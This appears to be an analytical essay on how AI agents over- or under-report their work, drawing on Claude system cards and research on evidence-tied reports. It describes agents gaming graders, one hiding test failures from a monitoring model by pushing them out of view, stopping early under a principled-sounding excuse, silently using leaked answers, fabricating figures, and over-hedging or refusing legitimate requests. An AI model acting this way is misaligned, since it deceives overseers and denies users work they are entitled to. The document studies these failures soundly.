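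These figures measure how often a model's report fails to disclose a failure, and they count omissions and overclaims together. Anthropic supplies the failed session, so the rate doesn't fall just because a newer model fails less often. That is an advantage over most of the rates reported earlier.

This test is limited because the model summarises work it did not do. If the four-fold figure in the announcement comes from this test, Opus 4.8 wrote none of the code involved. Admitting someone else's mistakes may be easier than admitting one's own. The GPT-4.1 models that Chaurasia and colleagues trained were much more willing to disown wrong answers they had never given than their own wrong answers.

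### Three more tests

Anthropic also tested whether the model would report numbers it had reason to distrust. The model receives or writes a small program for analysing data, and some of the data points are faulty. The program may handle them badly, for example by recording a broken measurement as zero. If ten sensors should each read 20 degrees and two are broken, recording those two as zero gives an average of 16.

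Earlier Claude models usually failed this test by reporting the number even though they had noticed that the logic was questionable. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never reported a false number.

In another test, the model must work out what value a program will use when one function silently caps the value another passes to it. A model that guesses from the variable names will get the answer wrong. Opus 4.7 made this mistake 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did.

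The last test uses a command-line tool that the model did not encounter in training. In one version, the user asks for the exact command and the model has no way to look it up, so it should say that it doesn't know. In the other, the user quotes a slightly wrong example from a teammate, and the model should check it with the tools provided. Opus 4.8 scored nearly perfectly on both, which Anthropic describes as more than a tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7.

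These tests differ in how well a model could do by expressing doubt every time:

| Test | Result for Opus 4.8 | Would constant doubt pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a partly failed session | Hid important problems 3.7% of the time | Yes |
| Analysis of faulty data | Never reported a false number | Partly, by giving no number |
| Tracing a value through misleading code | Never gave a wrong answer | Probably not |
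| Unknown command, no tools | Near-perfect | Yes |
| Unknown command, wrong example | Near-perfect | Probably not, because the model should check the example |

The code-tracing result is the best sign that Opus 4.8 became better at checking as well as more cautious. A model has to read several files to find the right value, and it can't get there just by warning that its answer might be wrong. But the task measures how well the model answers a question about code, not how accurately it reports its own work.

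Anthropic acknowledges that all of these are relatively simple "toy" evaluations. They are also short, and the company expects the model to hide problems mostly in long sessions. Results on longer tasks suggest that length matters. The later models Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 gave misleading reports on 59% to 83% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews.

### Two ways to reach 3.7%

Every session in the summary test contains a problem, so a model that warned of serious trouble in every summary, even when summarizing flawless work, could get a perfect score of zero if its warnings covered the real problems.

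Suppose that a model with Mythos Preview's 27.6% rate also gives needless warnings about 10% of sound sessions, and that 30 sessions in 100 are faulty. (The 10% and the 30 are invented.) It could reach 3.7% by becoming more cautious or by getting better at recognising faults. Under the equal-spread assumption of signal detection theory, the results would be:

| | Starting model | More cautious | Better at recognising faults |
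|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sessions with the fault left out | 27.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Sound sessions with a needless warning | 10% | 46% | 10% |
| Chance that a session with no warning is faulty | 12% | 3% | 2% |

Per 100 sessions, the cautious model would omit about seven fewer faults but add about 25 needless warnings, each of which the delegator could spend time checking. Anthropic's published rate is the same for both models.

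The company could tell them apart by also asking for summaries of repaired sessions, which would create paired cases like AgentAbstain's. Its broader audit doesn't include such a test. In the audit, other Claude models play users and set up scenarios, and a judge scores the resulting behaviour. The scores cover several kinds of dishonesty, including failure to disclose bad or lazy work. The closest measure of excessive doubt covers evasive or overly hedged answers on controversial topics, which is a different problem from a coding agent failing to say that a finished job is done.

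### Hesitation and hedging

Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave versions of it to its own staff and to outside users. One theme in their feedback was excessive hesitation. The model stopped early, paused to ask unnecessary questions, and sometimes told users to go to bed. Feedback on earlier versions also mentioned excessive hedging and a colder tone.

Stopping early and asking needless questions aren't underclaims, and neither are the unnecessary confirmations that OpenAI tracks. Excessive hedging is closer to the over-caveating defined at the start, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it occurred in final reports or ordinary conversation.

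The same users also complained that the model was overconfident and argumentative about facts. A model that had become more cautious about everything should have drawn fewer such complaints. It may have been overconfident in some situations and too hesitant in others, or different users may have disliked different things.

Anthropic notes that earlier models had drawn similar complaints and that some of the feedback didn't match its measurements. That is a good reason to be careful with the anecdotes. People also remember an irritating caveat better than its absence, and nobody reported how many sessions had none. But the published measurements don't show that the complaints about hedging are wrong, because none of the tests described above counts needless caveats on sound work.

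More complaints followed the release. Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade* quotes a Reddit user who called the model "too honest" and said every response now came with "a little asterisk". The user missed when the model "was just wrong sometimes" without flagging it. Another user called the model vehement and wordy. Others approved, including one who wanted models to move towards "maximal truth". Gizmodo had the impression that the critics were not a majority.

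Spokes Wiki's *Claude Opus 4.8*, which summarises a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a similar split. Some users found the model "refreshingly honest", while others complained of excessive hedging, refusals of legitimate requests, and a writing partner that "constantly undermines its own arguments".

The user in the first Reddit complaint doesn't say that the caveats were wrong. They preferred being told less about the model's mistakes, so they seem to accept that the mistakes were there. The caveats could be accurate warnings that the user didn't want, or warnings too minor to matter. None of the quoted complaints describes a real underclaim.

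Anthropic and OpenAI also have written rules that discourage needless hedging. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, lists needless caveats among the familiar faults of an over-cautious assistant. It also says the model should not convey more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gives a rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. By that rule, a model shouldn't add a caveat to every response, even if every caveat is true.

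Gizmodo expects developers to respond by letting users choose a chatbot's style. That would suit people who differ in how much detail they want, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an agent mentions a failing test, because users can't know in advance which warnings they would have wanted.

### Caveats written for a grader

Opus 4.8's behavior during training makes the caveats harder to interpret. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning, and found that in about 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

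In one example, the model had to schedule a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. It considered whether the grader's clock might be set earlier, though the task had not mentioned a grader, and did not ask the user about the date. Anthropic says such cases imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding.

This is a familiar explanation for overclaims, but it could also explain caveats, since the copies of o3 that Højmark and colleagues trained became far more honest when they had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. If the same happens with caveats, the ones a delegator reads will reflect the model's guess about its audience more than the state of the work.

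In one incident from Anthropic's internal use, an Opus 4.8 agent was working in a system where another language model read the end of the transcript and told the agent to continue if tests seemed to be failing. The agent decided that the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to generate enough clean output to push earlier mentions of failure out of the part the other model could see, then did so.

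Anthropic describes attempts to get past such graders as very rare. The agent in this incident was also trying to hide failure rather than exaggerate it. But an agent that can drop a word to satisfy a grader could presumably add a warning for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that this had little effect on the released model. The overt examples came from relatively early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear cases of similar reasoning in the final version. Opus 4.8 also made fewer misleading claims of success than earlier models, both during training and in tests. A model that mainly aimed to look successful would probably have made more of these claims.

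That argument is weaker for caveats. A model that had learned that graders reward disclosure would also make fewer false claims of success in tests, so the improvement fits either explanation. The absence of visible reasoning about graders doesn't rule out that the model learned this. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs of similar unwritten reasoning in what it calls a small but non-negligible fraction of training episodes.

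The model may also recognise the tests. Opus 4.8 consistently rated transcripts of real internal sessions as more realistic than simulated ones, except for a group of tests that ran on real isolated computers. Anthropic found only moderate changes in behaviour when it suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, but it doesn't report that experiment for the summary test.

Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of its assessment with the company's internal discussions, and published the resulting review. The review notes that no evaluation directly tests whether the model games its training. It also mentions that Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as "a principled limitation", a pattern that had attracted attention inside the company. The model's internal activity reportedly suggested that it was aware of taking a shortcut. Anthropic called the review broadly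 reasonable and agreed that better measurements of training-gaming are desirable.

The early stopping is the closest thing to evidence that a model was making a show of scruples. An agent that says it should not continue without approval is sometimes being conscientious, but if it stops because stopping is easier, it is giving an excuse that an honesty grader might well accept. This is the earlier problem of rewarding an agent for giving up, except that the agent now has a better-sounding reason. The review includes no example or rate, so it is unclear how common the pattern was.

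Two comparisons would help distinguish accurate caveats from those added for show. Accurate caveats should be much more common on faulty work than on sound work, and they should not become rarer when the model believes nobody is grading it. The published tests for Opus 4.8 include neither comparison for final reports.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic changes its tests from one model to the next, which makes the same measures hard to track. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released in June, covers fewer tests than the one for Opus 4.8. It keeps the test on faulty data but omits those on session summaries and unknown commands. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the faulty data test but better than earlier models.

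The description of that test also changed slightly. Opus 4.8 was supposed to fix the logic before reporting the number, while Sonnet 5 could instead flag the flaw and ask the user for guidance. That is reasonable behaviour, but it gives a hesitant model another way to pass.

Pilot users of Sonnet 5 again reported excessive hedging, this time on factual questions and when extracting information from documents. Here there is a measurement to set beside the anecdotes. On AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory, Sonnet 5 declined more questions than any earlier model in the comparison. The shares without a decimal point below are estimates from the published net scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones:

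| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 35.0% | 16% |
| Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 58% | 21.2% | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 73% | 20.9% | 5.7% |

Per 100 questions, Sonnet 5 declined about 11 more than Sonnet 4.6, with eight or nine fewer wrong answers and about two fewer right ones. If Sonnet 4.6 had declined another 11 questions at random, it would have lost about six right answers. So if the two models have learned roughly the same facts, Sonnet 5 was fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. As with OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, the totals don't show how many of those it would have answered correctly.

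Mythos 5, a much more capable model, gave fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 5 while declining only a fifth as many questions, because it knew more of the answers. Developers can therefore reduce false statements without adding more hedging, but for questions answered from memory, that may require a more knowledgeable model.

Sonnet 5's reluctance may have causes other than honesty training. Anthropic's systems had flagged the second half of the model's training run as unhealthy, and the company says the results may partly reflect that problem instead of a specific change in calibration.

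Sonnet 5 also shows that a model can both hedge too much and invent things too readily. Anthropic saw fabrication clearly increase during training, especially on tasks that lacked the information needed to solve them. In one case, a user asked for the total price of three water heaters and told the model to reply with only the figure. The model had no tools for looking up prices. It acknowledged "massive uncertainty" in its reasoning, then replied "$8,400.00". As with GPT-5.2 and the missing charts, a strict answer format left no room for the model's doubt.

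Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards, has the longest comparison of overclaiming. A classifier searched reinforcement-learning episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases. On a set of training tasks that the models shared, the results were:

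| Model | Episodes with a contradictory final report |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46% |
| More recent models before Mythos 5.1 | 0.16% to 0.30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |

The rates are far below those in the summary test because they include only blatant contradictions, measured as a share of all episodes, including successful ones. Some of the decline could therefore come from more capable models failing less often. Anthropic doesn't give the rate among failed episodes or separate overclaiming from any underclaiming.

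Its behavioural audit likewise found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models. But Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent models to state things it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to and the harm seemed low. It also declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, as one would expect if its threshold for answering were lower. Its overall score on these questions was about the same.

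The same card compares Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5, which was released in July. When an answer to a coding task had leaked into its working environment, Opus 5 was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to use it without telling the user. An agent that does this may truthfully report that its tests pass but omit how it got them to pass.

Reasoning about graders became easier to count, and it was common. A classifier looked for any mention of a grader in training tasks whose prompts had not mentioned one. Most of the long coding episodes at the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning contained such reasoning, and the rate changed little during training. Opus 5 was similar on matched coding tasks. The 0.1% reported for Opus 4.8 is not comparable, because it covered only speculation that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic believes most of the mentions in Mythos 5.1's training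 probably did not lead to gaming.

In training tasks about alignment and about being helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was about 5% by the end. That is mildly reassuring if a model learns to disclose its mistakes from these tasks, but the higher figure is the relevant one if it learns this mainly while coding.

### What honesty training may have caused

Something about Opus 4.8's training made it more likely to mention faults in a session it was asked to summarise. Greater ability alone probably doesn't explain this, because Mythos Preview was the stronger model overall but left out important problems more than seven times as often.

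Anthropic hasn't said what change in training produced the gains. Its announcement says it trains all its models to be honest, for instance by avoiding claims they can't support, so Opus 4.7 had an earlier version of this training. Opus 4.7 and the newer model also differ in many other ways, including coding ability and how readily they refuse requests. The company says its tests don't reuse the prompts or detailed scenarios from training, so the gains aren't just memorised answers, but this doesn't identify which part of the training produced them.

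The case that honesty training caused the hedging is weaker still. Complaints of this kind preceded Opus 4.8. The timing fits, and a model that raises more problems will raise more unimportant ones unless its judgement improves enough to compensate. But training against sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, fits about as well.

Anthropic's audits include a "wet blanket" score for a tone that is excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but scored worse on this measure, and Anthropic suggests that the two changes may be linked. Mythos 5.1 was also less sycophantic overall than Mythos 5 and scored worse on the same measure. The summary of reactions on Spokes Wiki offers a similar explanation for Opus 4.8's habit of undermining its own arguments. A model that has learned to challenge its user may also challenge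 its own finished work, even if no reward in training depended on the accuracy of its reports.

Training may be able to reduce excessive hedging without stopping a model from disclosing faults in its work. Anthropic associates the complaints about excessive hedging with earlier snapshots of Opus 4.8, and the final model disclosed problems in more than 96% of the faulty sessions. However, Anthropic published neither a hedging rate nor a summary-test result for those snapshots, and the complaints after release suggest that any reduction in hedging was incomplete.

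A developer could test the causal claim directly by training two copies of the same snapshot, one with the rewards for honest reporting and one without. Both copies would then summarise the same faulty sessions and repaired versions of them. Several pairs would be better than one, given how much disclosure varied between Feng and colleagues' otherwise identical runs. If the rewarded copies disclosed more faults and raised more problems with the repaired sessions, honesty training would have caused both.

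## Reports tied to evidence, and whether both errors can fall together

The delegator can't check a false "all tests pass" or a vague warning about edge cases without redoing much of the work. Developers can address both problems by changing the form of the report instead of retraining the model. If the agent has to say how it established each claim, false claims are easier to catch and general warnings are harder to include.

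### A report the delegator can check

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming completion should name the version it worked on, the conditions under which it checked the result, the record that supports the claim, and anything it has not verified. They apply this to the plugin that hung after an agent said it should start normally. In their version, the agent reports that the plugin initialised with a stand-in client and that startup in the real program remains to be checked. This leaves one doubt, which the user can settle by starting the program.

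Naming the version matters because agents sometimes test one version and deliver another. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly created agents in *AgentSWE*, the model vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Suppose the agent in the leap-day example fixed the crash, passed all 240 tests and signed up a test customer dated 29 February 2028. It did not look at renewals. An over-cautious agent might write:

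> I've updated the date handling, which should hopefully resolve the leap-day issue. Tests look good overall, though there may be edge cases I haven't considered, and behaviour could differ in other environments. Please review carefully before deploying.

The same work in a checkable form would read:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| **Verdict** | Succeeded. Customers can sign up on 29 February. |
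| **Version** | Commit 7c1e, not deployed. |
| **Evidence** | All 240 tests passed on this commit (log attached). Test customer 5512 signed up with the date 29 February 2028. |
| **Not checked** | Renewal for a customer who joined on 29 February, in a year without that date. |
| **Next step** | Run the renewal job for customer 5512 with the date set to 2029. |

The rewrite drops the warnings about edge cases and other environments because the agent had no evidence for them and the delegator could not act on them. It instead reports one real gap in the evidence, which a single run would fill.

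The verdict is a required field with a few allowed values, such as "succeeded", "failed", "partly done" and "could not determine". Agents need the last value for when they lack evidence, but they could also use it to avoid committing themselves. An agent that chooses it should therefore have to name the missing check.

Some instructions to agents already tie reports to evidence. jc-aiwiki's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a third-party copy of guidance from Anthropic, recommends telling the model to check each claim against a tool result before reporting progress. According to the guide, this "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports in Anthropic's internal testing, but that result covers only overclaims. An unofficial copy of a Claude Code prompt on CodeDocs Vault addresses both errors. It tells the model not to claim success when the output shows failures, and also not to hedge confirmed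 results, call finished work "partial" or repeat checks it has already made.

Yang and colleagues suggest measuring both errors by scoring three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one over-hedged. All three should earn the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should score well as a report. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, although one button had received only the supporting code. An accurate correction would keep the claim for the other places and flag the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but would hide the work the agent had done.

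### A required format after tool failures

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a structured report on a large scale. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool fails: a page will not load, an attachment is missing, a program crashes, the system denies permission or the data are out of date. The model must reply using only the user's request and a record of the failed call. A fifth of the requests are neutral. In the rest, the user adds pressure by hinting at an expected answer, stressing urgency, demanding a choice between options or asking the model to conceal the failure.

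The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The baseline asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The transparency instruction also banned unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose what it could not do. The evidence contract required four fields:

- **STATUS** gives the outcome, for example that the model could not summarise the attachment.
- **EVIDENCE** gives what the model observed, such as the error message.
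- **LIMITATION** gives what it therefore cannot know, such as the contents of the file.
- **NEXT ACTION** gives a way forward, such as uploading the file again.

Six models answered every task twice under each set of instructions, for a total of 3,600 responses.

| | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
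| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The plain instruction cut the false success rate from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. Under the contract, no model's rate exceeded 2%. At baseline, the rate was highest when models were under pressure to choose between options, at 85% for the first three models tested. A required place for limitations may help most in such cases, since strict answer formats also led GPT-5.2 to answer questions about missing charts.

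People labelled all 3,600 responses by hand, following rules fixed in advance. They saw the request, the failed call, the evidence a true success would have required, and the kinds of partial help still possible. They did not see the model's name or its instructions, but the contract's headings could reveal the instructions. Zhu and colleagues report no second, independent labelling, so it is hard to judge how consistent the labels are.

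The benchmark contains no successful tool calls, so it cannot measure how often models report failure when a call has succeeded. A model that wrote "STATUS: failed" every time and suggested a sensible next step would get a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for matched tasks in which the tool works. The rise in useful responses does not address the problem, because it was measured only on blocked tasks. Under each set of instructions, the rates of false successes and useful responses add up to between 97% and 100%, so the two measures may largely record the same change.

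The contract changed the wording, the decision rules and the layout together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Changing the layout alone may have little effect, since Rocchia's structured records left out everything that the prose left out. But those omissions concerned a query that never returned, whereas Zhu and colleagues showed the model an explicit failure. Silent faults are harder to report because the agent must first notice them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

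### Tracing each claim to a record

A separate program can link an agent's claims to the transcript, rather than trusting the agent to fill in an evidence field. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) introduces a tool that runs beside a coding agent and saves its messages, commands, outputs and file changes. A second model groups these records into steps and draws labelled links between them. For example, links might connect a changed file to the test that checked it, and that test to a claim in the final report. A reviewer can start from the claim and follow the links back to the raw records.

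In one trial, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its closing status mentioned one passing test run. From the links, the reviewer could see that an early run had covered the main behaviour and a later one had covered a fix for missing nodes.

LEDGER doesn't flag a claim that has no trace, so the reviewer has to notice that the supporting link is missing. Kim and colleagues leave the highlighting of unsupported claims to future work, and warn that the model that draws the links can make mistakes. A missing link could therefore mean that the agent had no evidence or that this model overlooked it. The paper describes two sessions and reports no error rates.

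Other systems act on unsupported claims automatically. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) checks claims about the results of agent evaluations. A verifier that lacks the necessary evidence must reject the claim or abstain, and may not fall back on a reported number. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) had an agent compare 2,335 factual claims with evidence and return doubtful ones to the author. It returned 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that were contradicted, unsupported or faced mixed evidence (89%), but also 295 of the 900 supported claims (33%). At these rates, if 90% of claims were supported, about three quarters of the returned claims would be supported. An agent that deleted every returned claim would overclaim less but omit about a third of its supported claims.

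Sauron, the verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), had fewer false alarms. It grades finished work against a list of criteria. An investigating model proposes claims about the work and gives the location of the evidence for each one. A separate component retrieves that evidence, compares exact values mechanically, and sends claims that need interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. If the component can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and returns the reason to the investigating model.

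They tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had already judged. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it missed about 3% of the unmet criteria, compared with 6% for Gandalf, the strongest rival. It also wrongly failed fewer of the criteria that the agent had met, an estimated 3% instead of 4% or 5%, based on the published precision. In a separate test, it caught 97% of planted faults and flagged 2% of clean versions. Both errors can therefore fall together when a checker looks up the evidence, as they did for Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector. But Sauron checks another agent's work, and an agent using it to write its own report might behave differently.

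Sauron also marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before reaching a decision. That is cautious for a grader, but an agent that followed the same rule in its reports would underclaim. A claim without a trace belongs under "not checked" unless there is evidence that it is false.

### Checking the end state again

Tracing can only find evidence that the agent collected, so the agent may need to look at the result once more. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that control robots do this. The agent must decide when a task is complete, and a hidden program judges the outcome. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 claimed completion after 82% of its failures, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so after 71%. In a later analysis of 23 tasks, Claude Code had made 70% of these false claims without looking again, and Codex 92%.

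By contrast, the agents seem not to have underclaimed at all. The published rates imply that both claimed completion after every successful attempt, about 550 in all. More checking could therefore hardly reduce underclaiming, but badly designed checks could cause it.

The researchers then added automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed each object:

| 60 attempts each | Failures | Failures claimed as complete |
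|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Agent told about failed actions | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions also retried automatically | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The false success rate fell, but the number of false claims, calculated from the published percentages, barely changed. The check has to cover the task as a whole, because a robot can pick up and place every block correctly and still build the wrong house.

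*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in agents' checks of whole solutions. The researchers found when each of ten command-line agents first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the official tests. They then compared the results with what the agent had concluded from its own checks.

| | Agent's checks found an error | Agent's checks found no error |
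|---|---|---|
| Solution wrong | 61% | about 38% |
| Solution correct | at most 10% | 90% |

The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time, so the weakness was the quality of the checks. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. When it found none, the solution was right only 52% of the time, partly because most first solutions were wrong. An agent that simply reported what its checks found would have a false success rate of about 38% and a false failure rate of up to 10%. The agents instead kept working, and their final solutions were right 25 percentage points more often than their first ones.

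Luo and colleagues also trained three small models to imitate a stronger model as it checked and repaired the small models' own solutions. After training, the share of tasks solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the models made a correct solution wrong in fewer than 2% of attempts. These figures measure the models' actions rather than their reports.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing both errors in final claims. Some simulated tools reported success when nothing had changed, and others reported failure when the change had gone through. Each agent faced the same situations with and without a way to query the true end state. Access to the query reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 matched pairs. Greater caution alone is unlikely to explain that drop, since an agent that always reported failure would be wrong whenever the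 change had gone through. But the figure combines false successes and false failures, so it doesn't show that both fell.

The benefit also depended on the model. Wrong claims fell by 35 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but did not fall for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang explains that GPT-5.6 Sol already reported more conservatively and avoided these errors without the query.

A check made too early can cause an underclaim. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes databases that take time to show a change, so an agent that looks immediately may find the old value. The paper's checks can return "true", "false" or "unknown", and the software waits and looks again when the result is "unknown". On a simulated task that included sending one welcome message, the agent repeated an action in 72% of runs under the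 worst conditions when it retried without checking, compared with 20% when it used the checks. The study did not measure final reports, but an agent that repeats a completed action has acted on the mistaken belief that the action failed, and the same belief would produce a false failure report.

### Where evidence runs out

An agent that chooses its own evidence can leave out anything that reflects badly on its work. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. The delegator therefore needs an advance list of the items to check, such as the 240 proofs in OverclaimBench, and a log, which the agent can't edit, of the files it opened. Comparing the two shows which items the agent didn't open, even if it never mentions them.

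An agent's evidence can be honest but weak. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to restore the same indexes, which speed up searches, in new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the code stopped early for tables that already had a certain kind of key, so it never restored their indexes. Naming the two tests would have made the report easier to question, but only for readers who knew that such tables existed.

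When the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result. The robot study gives this some support. A new judge that saw only the final images available to the agent recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model with a fresh context. Because those figures cover only false claims, a judge that rejected every claim would have scored 100%.

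Checking also costs money, about $3 per task for Sauron's grading. If 7% of an agent's success claims were false, as in Advani's customer-service tests, and the check caught 97% of the bad work, the check would be worth running only when accepting a bad result cost more than about $44. For cheaper mistakes, the agent should list what it has not checked rather than run the check.

For some tasks, such as redesigning a home page or preparing a morning briefing, no test can show whether the agent succeeded. "Done" may then mean only that the agent stopped. A more informative report would list the criteria the agent met, those it missed and those that depend on the delegator's taste. Sanayei and colleagues' tasks averaged 26 criteria each, and the agent missed about 30% of all the criteria, so a single "done" or "failed" would have left out most of what a delegator needed to know.

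A probability, such as "70% likely that the new page increases sign-ups this month", suits work whose outcome will become clear later. It has to refer to something that someone will observe, or nobody can check the agent's calibration. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends stating what the agent checked, and where, separately from its confidence. The list of checks remains useful even if the agent's confidence is as uninformative as the confidence of Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer.
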